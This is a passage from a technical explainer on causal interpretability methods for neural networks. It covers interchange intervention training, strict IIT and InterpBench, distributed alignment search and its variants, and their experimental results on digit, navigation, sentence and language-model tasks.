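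Swaps also put the network into states that no input produces, such as h1 = 0.45 with h2 = 0.5 in the original "and" network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41r from zero. With enough swaps, the same happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

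Such a state is harmless if the later layers respond to it as they would to a natural one, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs do not activate. IIT trains the network directly on these states, so it could in principle create such a pathway. The network would then produce the right outputs after swaps through a process it does not use on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues reduce this risk with an extra loss that keeps swapped states close to natural ones, though they use it when searching for an alignment rather than in IIT.

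### Swaps between variables of the same kind

A causal model often has several variables that hold the same kind of value. For example, one task in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* uses pictures of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, which is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The causal model has one variable for each of the four digits, and each variable can take any value from 0 to 9.

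A typed swap takes the value of one variable in the source run and puts it into a different variable in the base run:

TypedSwap(M, b, s, V, V′) = the output of M on b, with V′ held at V(s).

In the network, a typed swap copies the activations of Π(V) in the source run into Π(V′) in the base run, so the two groups must be the same size. Training on typed swaps pushes the network to represent a 3 in the same way wherever it appears. The training pictures never have a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and they leave out other digits at the two bottom positions. A typed swap can put a 3 from elsewhere into the neurons for the top right, so the later layers are trained on a case that no training picture contains. Without typed swaps, IIT did only slightly better than ordinary training on the missing combinations.

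Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, applied the idea to spelling. Most language models read text in chunks of several letters and don't reliably learn which letters a chunk contains. One task is to reverse a string. With "abc" as the base and "def" as the source, a typed swap can put the source's first letter into the variable for the base's third letter. The causal model then returns "dba" instead of "cba", and "dba" becomes the label. In the network, the swap copies the block of 16 numbers set aside for one letter. If training only swapped the third letter for another third letter, the block could encode the position along with the letter. Typed swaps penalise this because they require a block to work in any position.

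Huang and colleagues also used the result to handle chunks that did not appear in training. They averaged the blocks for each letter over known chunks, then spelled out each new chunk by inserting the averages one letter at a time.

### What other training signals leave open

Ordinary training on output labels corrects the network only in states that arise on single inputs, so any effect on swaps is accidental. In the "and" network, an ordinary training step of size 0.1 on the input (1, 1) alone repairs all six failed swaps. A step of the same size on the summed loss for all four inputs keeps every answer correct, but moves the output for the swap in the example from −0.05 to −0.08, further from "true".

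Multi-task training uses the causal model's intermediate values as extra labels. It attaches a small classifier, or probe, to the aligned neurons and trains both the classifier and the network so that the classifier predicts V. This ensures that V can be read from the aligned neurons, but not that later layers use it. For example, the hand-built adding network described earlier has a neuron that holds x + y exactly but has an output weight of zero. A classifier can already read the sum from this neuron, so multi-task training has nothing to correct. Under IIT, the network's answer after the swap described earlier is too low, and the resulting update raises the neuron's output weight above zero.

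Data augmentation uses the causal model to label new inputs. In the digit task, one can paste a digit from one picture into another and use the causal model to compute the answer. This resembles a swap but changes the picture rather than the network, so the network can still store the digit anywhere. Augmentation also cannot distinguish between two procedures that agree on every input. The two formulas for (o1 and o2) or o3 have the same truth table, so they give every new input the same label. Swapping the intermediate variable p, however, gives labels that come from one specific formula.

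Multi-task training makes a variable readable, and IIT makes it affect the output. In the original experiments, combining the two often worked better than using either alone.

### Closing the routes around the alignment

IIT never swaps neurons that are not aligned with a variable, so those neurons may still affect the output. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the causal model 3x + 2 and a network with three internal parts, only one of which is aligned. Suppose the parts are h1 = 3x, h2 = x and h3 = −x, the output is h1 + h2 + h3 + 2, and h1 is aligned with the variable V = 3x. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping h1 gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, which matches the causal model. The same holds for every other pair of inputs because h2 and h3 cancel out, so the IIT loss is zero. But swapping h2 alone gives 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 instead of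 5, so an engineer who relied on the causal model and edited h2, assuming it had no effect, would get wrong answers.

Strict IIT, the remedy that Gupta and colleagues propose, also swaps unaligned parts and trains the network to give its usual answer regardless. If U is an unaligned part and y_b is the correct answer for the base input, the additional loss is

L_strict(θ) = Σ Loss(y_b, Swap(N_θ, b, s, U)).

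Each round of training makes three updates: one for a swap of an aligned part, one for a swap of an unaligned part, and one for the ordinary task.

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, built with Strict IIT to test interpretability methods on networks whose mechanism is known. For 85 of the models, the causal model is a short program that a tool called Tracr compiled into transformer weights. A compiled network follows its program by construction, but most of its weights are zero, which makes it a poor stand-in for a trained one. Strict IIT therefore trains a new network to follow the same program, with weights much more like those of ordinary training. The remaining model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary".

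Gupta and colleagues compared plain and strict IIT on their 16 main programs. All the networks scored 100% on swaps of aligned parts. In networks trained with plain IIT, swapping certain unaligned parts often changed the output. With strict IIT, swapping an unaligned part changed the output at most 9% of the time, and for most parts it never did. This is strong evidence that unaligned parts can affect the output in practice after plain IIT, and that strict IIT's extra loss largely prevents this.

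Strict IIT does not remove a contribution from an unaligned part that is the same on every input. For example, a part that always holds the number 2 could supply the constant in 3x + 2, and no swap would reveal it. Setting parts to zero reveals such contributions, and in one of the models zeroing an unaligned part changed the output every time. Gupta and colleagues accept that their networks may not entirely follow the intended mechanism, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can put a network into an unnatural state. The training also swaps unaligned parts only one at a time. When the team replaced all of them at once with their average values or with zero, accuracy fell sharply in some models, particularly those that output a number rather than a category.

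Researchers have since used strict IIT to produce networks that follow a chosen procedure. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list first and two that look for duplicates. They trained 100 networks on each procedure, with two to six layers, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. They then used the networks to test a measure of whether two networks follow the same procedure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the measure averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding ones. Ordinary training would not have allowed this test, because nobody would have known which procedure each network had learned.

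The method takes a lot of computing time and often fails. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a six-layer model for the "John and Mary" task that took 70 hours to train on a single high-end graphics processor. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues tried to add 30 programs to InterpBench. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. They also found that 48 of the models already in InterpBench duplicate the mechanism of eight others, at the level of detail the benchmark scores.

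## How the two kinds of network differ in experiments

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, which introduced IIT, compares it with other training methods on three tasks: reading digits in a picture, following commands in a grid world, and judging how two sentences are related. It reports behavioural accuracy and IIA for each network. The networks are small by current standards, but the study has useful controls. Any gain from IIT could come from the causal model shaping the network's internal states or from the extra labels the model supplies, which ordinary training lacks. Comparing IIT with data augmentation, and with a version that leaves out typed swaps, helps separate these effects.

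### Digits in new positions

In the digit-pointer task, the top-left digit selects which of the other three digits is the answer. The training pictures never have a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. The held-out test measures how well a network performs on these missing combinations of digit and position.

The network was ResNet18, a standard image classifier. The researchers aligned the variable for each digit with the matching quadrant of an early layer. They found that this spatial match was necessary and that layers closer to the output did not work.

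| Training method | Accuracy, training | Accuracy, held-out | IIA, training | IIA, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 99.64% | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| IIT without typed swaps | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| Data augmentation | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.60% | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

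All six networks did almost perfectly on the training pictures, but three of them scored zero on the missing combinations, where guessing would be right about one time in ten. They probably did worse than guessing because a pointer of 0 to 3 never appeared with an answer of 1, 2 or 3 in training, so they could learn to rule those answers out.

On familiar pictures, the ordinary network had an IIA of 88.80%, only about ten points below the IIT network. The researchers attribute this to the design of ResNet18, whose early layers keep information from each part of a picture in the corresponding part of the layer. On the held-out pictures, the gap in IIA grew to 74 points.

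The version of the IIT network without typed swaps had the highest training IIA of all six networks, but got fewer than one in a thousand of the held-out pictures right. This is strong evidence that the match between the IIT network's internal states and the causal model was not what made it generalise. Without typed swaps, the network never has to handle a 3 at the top right during training.

Data augmentation that pasted a random quadrant of one picture over a random quadrant of another was enough to reach 90.90% on the held-out test. If the digits are evenly distributed, about one in twelve of these new pictures has a missing digit in the position the pointer selects, and random typed swaps produce such cases at the same rate. The three methods that recombined digits across positions all scored above 90%, while the other three all scored below 0.1%.

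Most of the gain in this task therefore came from information about the missing combinations. IIT beat augmentation by about three points in both accuracy and IIA. Structure might explain this remaining gain, but chance could too, because the results include no measure of how much scores varied between runs.

The alignment also limits what IIA can show here. The aligned layer comes right after the network's first pooling step, where each activation still depends on a small patch of the picture, so swapping a quadrant of that layer is almost the same as pasting one digit over another in the picture. A network could give the predicted output after every swap without having recognised any digit by that point. A high IIA shows that the later layers process the four quadrants as separate, interchangeable parts, but the aligned neurons may hold strokes and edges rather than a digit's value, such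 as 3.

### Commands in a grid world

In the navigation task, a network receives a command, such as to walk to a yellow square, together with a grid containing an agent and several objects. It has to produce the full sequence of actions that takes the agent to the target. The causal model works in four steps:

1. Read the target's size, colour and shape from the command.
2. Find the object in the grid that fits this description.
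3. Work out how far away it is horizontally and vertically.
4. Produce the actions.

The network used a convolutional part to read the grid and two LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, one to read the command and the other to write the actions. At the noun in the command, the first LSTM produced 75 numbers. The researchers aligned 25 of them with size, 25 with colour and 25 with shape. The second LSTM started from a state of 100 numbers, and they aligned half with the vertical distance and half with the horizontal distance.

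Four tests each held back one kind of example:

- **New colour:** training included yellow circles and red squares as targets, but no yellow squares.
- **New size:** training included big cylinders and small squares, but no small cylinders.
- **New direction:** no target in training was south-west of the agent. The agent starts facing east, so reaching such a target takes three left turns.
- **New length:** no training example needed more than ten actions, while the test examples needed 11 to 13.

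An answer counted as correct only if the whole sequence was right. Each cell below gives behavioural accuracy and then IIA, as percentages averaged over three runs.

| Training method | New colour | New size | New direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.98 / 44.26 | 41.67 / 35.57 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 5.72 / 0.30 |
| Multi-task | 76.91 / 68.42 | 39.46 / 45.83 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 9.05 / 0.19 |
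| IIT | 74.12 / 70.63 | 65.65 / 65.18 | 0.26 / 5.24 | 10.20 / 4.75 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.37 / 70.73 | 74.84 / 75.34 | 14.72 / 11.79 | 25.82 / 8.49 |

IIT's advantage is clearest for new sizes, where IIT added 24 points of accuracy and multi-task training added none. For new colours, the two methods differed by about three points, which is less than the variation between runs. Training the network to make the intermediate values readable was apparently enough in that case.

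The results in the last two columns are much weaker. With IIT alone, the network reached a south-west target 0.26% of the time. Adding multi-task training raised this to 14.72%, but the network still failed on about six commands in seven. On longer sequences, the network trained with both methods got about a quarter right, with an IIA of only 8.49%. Its correct answers on long sequences are therefore poor evidence that it computes and uses the two distances as the causal model does.

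Swaps could supply missing combinations in this task too, even though none of the swaps were typed. Suppose the base command asks for a red square and the source command for a yellow circle. Swapping the colour variable changes the causal model's target to a yellow square, which no training command mentions. Similarly, combining the horizontal distance to a target in the north-west with the vertical distance to one in the south-east gives the position of a target in the south-west. The IIT loss, as defined, covers all such pairs. The study did not test augmentation on this task, so it is unknown how much of the gain for new sizes came from these extra cases. The result for new directions suggests that the extra cases are not always enough.

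### Equal answers from different internal states

The sentence task comes closest to separating internal structure from accuracy. It is the harder task from the earlier tests on BERT, but this time the causal model was a simplified version of the tree, with one intermediate variable for the relation between the two verb phrases.

One sentence pair is "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The causal model first compares "happily eats some stale bread" with "eat some bread" and computes that the first entails the second. It then combines this result with the remaining words and classifies the sentences as contradictory.

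The researchers aligned the variable with BERT's activations at the verb of the first sentence, and trained a separate network for each of layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. With layer 6 or later, IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%. Accuracy was lower when the variable was in the earliest layers, probably because the relation depends on words from both sentences and BERT needs several layers to combine information about them in one position.

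Data augmentation replaced the verb phrases in one pair of sentences with those from another pair and used the causal model to label the result. The augmented network answered perfectly, but its IIA was very low. Its answers alone would not have distinguished it from the best IIT networks, but replacing the activations at the verb with those from another input would have quickly revealed the difference. The IIT network's answers would have changed as the causal model predicts, while the augmented network's usually would not have.

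Extra information cannot easily explain this difference, because both networks trained on recombined verb phrases with labels from the same causal model. Both also solved the task. They differed in whether the recombination took place in the text or inside the network. This is good evidence that IIT can give a network an internal structure that it does not need to be accurate.

The augmented network may still have the variable. IIT trained its network to keep the relation at the place that was later tested. Augmentation did not train its network to use that place, so the relation might be at another word or spread over several words. A fairer comparison would search each network for the best alignment before measuring IIA. The choice of place mattered less in the digit task, because the design of ResNet18 largely fixes where information about each digit can be. This may be why the augmented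 network reached an IIA of 92% in that task.

For some purposes, though, a known location matters most. Someone who wants to monitor the relation between two phrases can read it from a place chosen in advance in the IIT network, but would first have to find it in the augmented one.

### Learning from another network's swaps

Later studies used the same loss but replaced the small causal graph with a trained network. Their results are encouraging, but they provide less evidence about internal structure than the BERT comparison does.

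*Causal Distillation for Language Models* trained small students to imitate a twelve-layer BERT. Ordinary distillation trains a student to match its teacher's outputs and some of its internal activations, and the new method adds the IIT loss. The researchers trained each version 15 times on a collection of Wikipedia text.

For six-layer students, the swaps lowered average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 15.69 to 13.59. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, rose from 75.80 to 76.67, and the share of exactly correct answers on a question-answering test rose from 70.23% to 71.96%. Three-layer students gained more. Their perplexity fell from 29.51 to 24.85, and their GLUE score rose from 67.42 to 69.36. Aligning every student layer with part of the teacher gave lower perplexity than aligning only one or two layers.

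The best six-layer student reached 97% of the GLUE score of DistilBERT, a student of the same size trained on about 33 times as much text. Ordinary distillation on the smaller collection already reached 95%, so the gain was only about two percentage points.

These are improvements in task performance, and the study did not report IIA. A student could score higher simply because each swap gives it another teacher output to learn from. Ruling this out would require giving an ordinary student just as many extra teacher outputs on new sentences, and testing both students with swaps they had not trained on.

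*CAuSE* uses the IIT loss to train an explanation, leaving the weights of the network being explained unchanged. That network is a trained classifier that handles images and text together, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive. GPT-2 small, a language model, receives the classifier's internal representation of the input and writes a sentence explaining the decision. A copy of the classifier's final layers then predicts the decision from GPT-2's output. During training, the loss swaps a random 20% of the neurons in the original final layers and in the copy, and penalises differences between the two predictions.

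The researchers compared the full method with a version trained only to write explanations and imitate the classifier's outputs. They changed the internal representation until the classifier's decision changed, then checked whether the explainer's decision changed too. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of how often the explainer names any valid decision after such a change and how well the decisions it names agree with the classifier's. Across four classifiers and three datasets, the full method had the highest combined score in ten of twelve comparisons.

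One comparison used a classifier called CLIP+MFB on the meme dataset. Agreement with the classifier on ordinary inputs was 98.8% for the imitator and 99.3% for the full method, but after the changes to the representation, their combined scores were 10.5 and 52.7. Almost all of this gain came from the explainer naming a decision more often, in 50.1% of cases rather than 5.7%. When it did name one, its agreement with the classifier fell from 67.9% to 55.4%. The full method also adds a penalty that keeps the copied layers' weights close to the originals, so the improvement is not necessarily due to the swaps.

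All the swaps take place in the layers that make the decision, so they do not test the reason that GPT-2 gives, and the written explanations need separate evidence. When asked whether there was a storm in a picture, one classifier answered yes, and the explainer wrote "yes because it is black and white". This might reveal that the classifier relies on a shortcut, as *CAuSE* suggests. Testing this would require changing the colours in the picture and seeing whether the answer changed.

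### An intermediate variable in GPT-2

In language models, too, nearly identical outputs can accompany large internal differences. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the "John and Mary" example, in which the answer is the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier worked out an algorithm for this task and assigned its steps to 26 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Some of the heads signal which name to avoid, and others then copy the remaining name to the output.

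Condensation is meant to make the network do the task with fewer connections. Each round removes the connections that seem least important and trains a small set of added weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's output probabilities. If accuracy on the task or general language ability falls too far, the method undoes the cut and makes a smaller one. For GPT-2, it typically kept 58 of 2,041 connections.

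Senthil Kumar then ran swaps on three versions: the condensed circuit, a circuit of similar accuracy found without changing any weights, and the unmodified model. When the swap replaced the output of the heads that copy the name, IIA was 99.5%, 98.5% and 99.5% respectively. When it replaced the signal about which name to avoid, IIA was 93.0%, 73.5% and 64.5%. These are medians over three runs with 200 prompt pairs each, and for the second swap the ranges for the three versions do not overlap. Swapping randomly chosen heads produced the predicted answer at most 4% of the time.

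A researcher who tested only the output variable would have found all three versions equally faithful to the algorithm. That test is easy to pass because the heads that copy the name feed directly into the answer. Swapping the earlier signal is harder to pass because later parts of the network must also use that signal as the algorithm describes.

In this study, the condensed model was trained to match the original model's outputs, without IIT or labels from Wang and colleagues' algorithm, so its higher score cannot come from training on the algorithm it was tested against. A plausible explanation is that other heads in the unmodified model carry the same signal, so replacing it in the named heads leaves a second copy. Condensation removes many of these duplicate paths. The condensed circuit contained 24 heads, while the circuit from the unmodified weights contained 61, most of which have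 no role in the published algorithm.

Size may therefore account for much of the difference. When Senthil Kumar cut the unmodified circuit down to the same number of connections, it performed no better than guessing in two of three runs. In the remaining run it did the task correctly 88.5% of the time and scored 84.5% on the swap of the intermediate variable, compared with 96.5% for the condensed circuit. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that retraining helped beyond the reduction in size.

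The condensed circuit also belongs to an altered network, so its high score is evidence about that network. The unmodified GPT-2 still fails about a third of the same swaps. The simpler mechanism also came with poorer prediction of ordinary text, as condensation raised perplexity by a median of 9% across the eight models in the study.

### Larger models

None of these experiments used IIT to make a large language model follow a small causal graph. The largest classifier in *CAuSE* has about two billion parameters, but its weights stayed fixed while the explainer learned to match it. Senthil Kumar condensed models with up to four billion parameters, but reported the swap scores only for GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million.

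Strict IIT has produced the clearest examples of networks with a known mechanism, but they are tiny. The "John and Mary" model in InterpBench represents each word with 64 numbers, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues warn that results may not carry over to language models, because each of their models performs only one algorithm, while a language model handles many subtasks at once. In 2026, Tan and colleagues still used such small networks to evaluate their method, because they knew of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

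Training is also difficult because the losses conflict. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, point out that the ordinary loss encourages the network to use all its parts, while strict IIT's extra loss discourages it from using the unaligned ones. Gupta and colleagues had found that updating the weights separately for each loss worked better than a single update for the total. Anders and Garriga-Alonso got the single update to work by making the optimiser discount past steps faster. They also swapped random groups of unaligned parts, because swapping only one at a time might let two parts learn to compensate for each other. They trained small models in which several known procedures share the same layers, a step towards the mixture found in a language model.

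A convincing test on a large language model would compare copies trained ordinarily, with data augmentation, and with IIT. Once the copies gave equally good answers, researchers could search each one for the best alignment and compare IIA on new inputs, separately for each intermediate variable. They would also need to measure performance on unrelated tasks, because a structure that helps with one kind of question might make the model worse at others.

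## How a variable is located in a trained network

Developers train most networks only on outputs, so nobody has decided in advance where an intermediate variable should be, or whether the network should have one. A researcher must therefore search for an alignment before running the swap test. Without a search, a failed swap may only mean that the variable is somewhere else, as may have been the case in the BERT network trained with data augmentation.

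### Neurons, directions and curves

Every search for a variable rests on an assumption about how networks encode values. The simplest assumption is that each variable has its own neurons, which means one can test groups of neurons one at a time. This quickly becomes impractical, because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, estimated that testing them all would take 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 19 years, whereas their own method took 502 seconds.

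Ordinary training does little to make a network keep a variable in separate neurons. Each layer takes weighted sums of the neurons before it, so it can use a value spread over many neurons as easily as one held by a single neuron. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued in 1986 that concepts can be patterns across neurons, with each neuron taking part in several patterns. Such a pattern is a direction in the space of activations. In a layer of two neurons with activations h1 and h2, for example, the value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6h1 + 0.8h2. The direction (1, 0) is the special case that uses only the first neuron. Many researchers now assume that networks encode concepts as directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis.

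Representing some values seems to require a curve. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, gives the example of language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose the angle around the circle represents the day, and the distance from the centre represents something else, such as the model's certainty. If the base state is (2, 0) and the source state is (0, 1), replacing both of the base's coordinates with the source's changes the day and the certainty together. Replacing only one gives (0, 0) or (2, 1), and neither combines the source's day with the base's certainty. To get the correct state, (0, 2), one converts both states to angle and distance, replaces the base's angle with the source's, and converts back. Kim generalises this by allowing any invertible non-linear map for the conversion.

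### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, assumes that variables are directions. In IIT, the researcher fixes the alignment and training changes the network. DAS freezes the network and changes the alignment. The researcher chooses a layer and a number k of coordinates for the variable, and the search repeats these steps:

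1. Run the network on the base and source inputs, and record the layer's activations h_b and h_s.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R, which re-describes them in new coordinates.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate back, and let the rest of the network run from there.
5. Compare the output with the causal model's output after the same swap, and adjust R slightly to bring the two closer.

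Let m be a list with 1 for each of the first k coordinates and 0 for the others, and let ∘ stand for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The activations after the swap are

h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R·h_b + m ∘ R·h_s],

and the quantity to minimise is

L_DAS(R) = Σ Loss(Swap(C, b, s, V), output of N on b with the layer set to h_new).

This is the IIT loss, but training adjusts R instead of the weights. If the causal model has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the search can turn the coordinates but not stretch them. If R leaves the activations unchanged, the swap is an ordinary swap of neurons.

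The paper illustrates this with another "and" network, whose two hidden neurons are

- h1 = 0.940x1 − 0.342x2
- h2 = 0.342x1 + 0.940x2

The weights are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. The network outputs true if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above 0. That sum is 0.08 for the input (1, 1) and negative for the other three, so every answer is correct.

Suppose we align V1 = x1 with the neuron h1, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The causal model returns true after the swap. In the network, h1 becomes 0.598 while h2 stays at 0.940, so the output is −0.26, or false. Now rotate the layer back by 20°:

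- y1 = 0.940h1 + 0.342h2
- y2 = −0.342h1 + 0.940h2

In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), the same as their inputs. Swapping y1 gives (1, 1), which rotates back to h1 = 0.598 and h2 = 1.282. The output is 0.08, which counts as true.

DAS has to find this angle from the outputs alone. The table below shows the network's output when y1 points in different directions, for two swaps that should both give true. An angle of 0° means swapping the neuron h1 itself.

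| Angle of y1 | Base (0, 1), source (1, 1) | Base (1, 1), source (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| 10° | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| 20° | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 30° | 0.14 | −0.16 |

At 0°, the first swap fails, and its loss falls as the angle increases. At 30°, the second swap fails, and its loss falls as the angle decreases. Together, the two losses move the search towards an angle in between. For this network, any angle between 14° and 23° passes all 32 swaps, so even a perfect IIA does not determine a single direction for the variable.

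### Are both pairs equal?

The original experiment used hierarchical equality, a task from psychology. As in the earlier task with four shapes, the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does, but the items are arbitrary objects. The natural causal model again has one intermediate variable for each pair, representing whether its two items are equal.

Geiger and colleagues represented each object by a list of random numbers and trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples. The trained network answered every test example correctly, including those with new objects. They compared the natural causal model with two others that also solve the task. One computes only the first relation separately. In the other, the only intermediate variable stores the first object, so the last step does all the computation.

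The next table gives IIA for each causal model and layer. The DAS results are for layers of 16 neurons with eight coordinates per variable. Half of the labels are true, so guessing would score about 0.50.

| Causal model | Layer | DAS | Best block of neighbouring neurons | Neurons closest to the DAS directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Both relations | 2 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
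| Both relations | 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| First relation only | 1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| First relation only | 2 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| First relation only | 3 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| First object | 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| First object | 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| First object | 3 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A researcher who tested only neurons would have wrongly concluded that this network does not compute the two relations. The two variables take up the whole layer when each has eight coordinates, but one coordinate each was enough for an IIA of 0.88. The relations disappear after layer 1, probably because the network has combined them into the answer by then.

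A subspace that appears to represent whether the first two items are equal might instead store the two items and leave the comparison to later layers. To check this, the researchers kept the first rotation fixed and searched within that subspace for a second rotation that isolated the first item. The IIA was only 0.51, so the subspace seems to hold the relation rather than the two items.

The same check gave a different result for BERT on the earlier noun-pair task. In the ninth layer, DAS found directions that acted as a variable for the relation between the two nouns, with an IIA of 1.00. But a second search showed that half of those directions could be used to swap the identity of a single noun, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT was apparently storing the identity of each noun, although the perfect score alone would have suggested that it had already computed the relation.

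### The search optimises its own evidence

DAS chooses the rotation that makes the network agree with the causal model, and researchers then cite that agreement as evidence for the causal model. Each score in the table is the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs used to fit the rotation. Geiger and colleagues also measured accuracy on 19,200 separate pairs. Held-out pairs are essential because a rotation with enough adjustable parameters could match chance patterns in the pairs it was fitted to.

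They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which had learned no procedure and got half the answers right by chance. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a space that large happens to contain directions that push the output the right way. The researchers take the experiment as a sign that DAS cannot create new behaviour from random structure. The results for small layers support this, but those for large layers mean that an untrained control should be as large as the network under study.

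A causal model can also score high because it specifies very little of the calculation. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. They tested several causal models by running DAS at every layer with 256 coordinates. One causal model, which adds all three numbers in a single step and passes the total to the output, had perfect IIA at every layer, even the first four, where DAS could still find the three numbers separately. If a swap replaces all the relevant information about the input, the network gives the source's answer regardless of how much of the sum it has already computed.

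The causal models that add two numbers first are more informative because they can fail. The best of these computes x + y first, perhaps because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. But even this model was only partly accurate in the middle layers. At layer 11, DAS could find only the total.

### A price range in Alpaca

DAS still requires a researcher to choose the number of coordinates, which could be anything from 1 to 4,096 in a layer of a language model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed this choice in *Interpretability at Scale* with a variant called Boundless DAS. It replaces the zeros and ones in m with values in between, so that a coordinate can be partly swapped. During training, these values move towards 0 or 1 as the method learns where the block for each variable begins and ends. Successful searches needed only 5–10% of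 the coordinates.

The researchers used it on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with seven billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and told Alpaca to say yes if the amount was within the range and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The table gives the highest IIA at any of the layers and words tested, and the approximate score with a random rotation.

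| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two causal models are compatible, since the first describes part of the second. Taking the best score from several locations and runs inflates all four scores, but the gap between the upper and lower halves of the table is too large for that to explain. The results were good evidence that Alpaca checked the two limits separately, and the first of their kind for a general-purpose model of this size.

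The controls show how much of a score can come from the search itself. The researchers ran Boundless DAS on a network with the same architecture as Alpaca but random weights, which could not do the task at all. IIA still reached 69% at some words, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. The search could even find directions that made this network answer "dog" or "give" instead of yes or no. On this task, an IIA of about 70% is therefore almost no evidence about the causal model.

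The directions found in the random network scored 0% on all the new prompts. But in Alpaca, directions fitted on prompts with a range of $5.49 to $8.49 had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on prompts with a range of $2.51 to $5.51.

### Choosing the words to swap

In a language model, researchers must also choose which words' activations to swap, since each word has its own. They often choose the last piece of a name, such as "nna" in "Vienna". *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to make this choice. This network takes a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", and selects the words and the directions.

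HyperDAS was tested on RAVEL, a set of questions about the attributes of cities, Nobel laureates and other things. A good swap changes the chosen attribute, such as a city's country, but leaves others, such as its language, unchanged. The score averages how often each of these happens. In Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7 and an earlier version of DAS with hand-picked words scored 76.0, but HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation.

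A search this powerful can raise its score without finding the variable. If the second network can detect which attribute the base prompt asks about, it can make an effective swap only when that attribute is the chosen one. Sun and colleagues therefore hid that part of the prompt from it. They also had to penalise swaps that mixed the activations of many words. When the penalty was too weak or too strong, the search scored about 94% on one test when it could mix words, but failed when each word could be paired with only one other.

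Even with these safeguards, HyperDAS often read the value from the last token of a city's name in the source prompt and wrote it into the second-last token of the city's name in the base prompt. If a variable has a location, one would expect to read and write it there. A version trained to treat the two prompts alike scored 76.9, barely above the older method, although most of the drop from the original's score came from questions about verbs. The original's higher score is therefore better evidence that HyperDAS can control the model than that it has found where the model stores the variable.

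### The MIB benchmark and its current results

MIB has a separate track for locating causal variables. Participants submit a location in a network and an invertible map, and the organisers measure IIA. For most tasks, the organisers keep some test inputs secret, which makes it harder to fit the map to the test.

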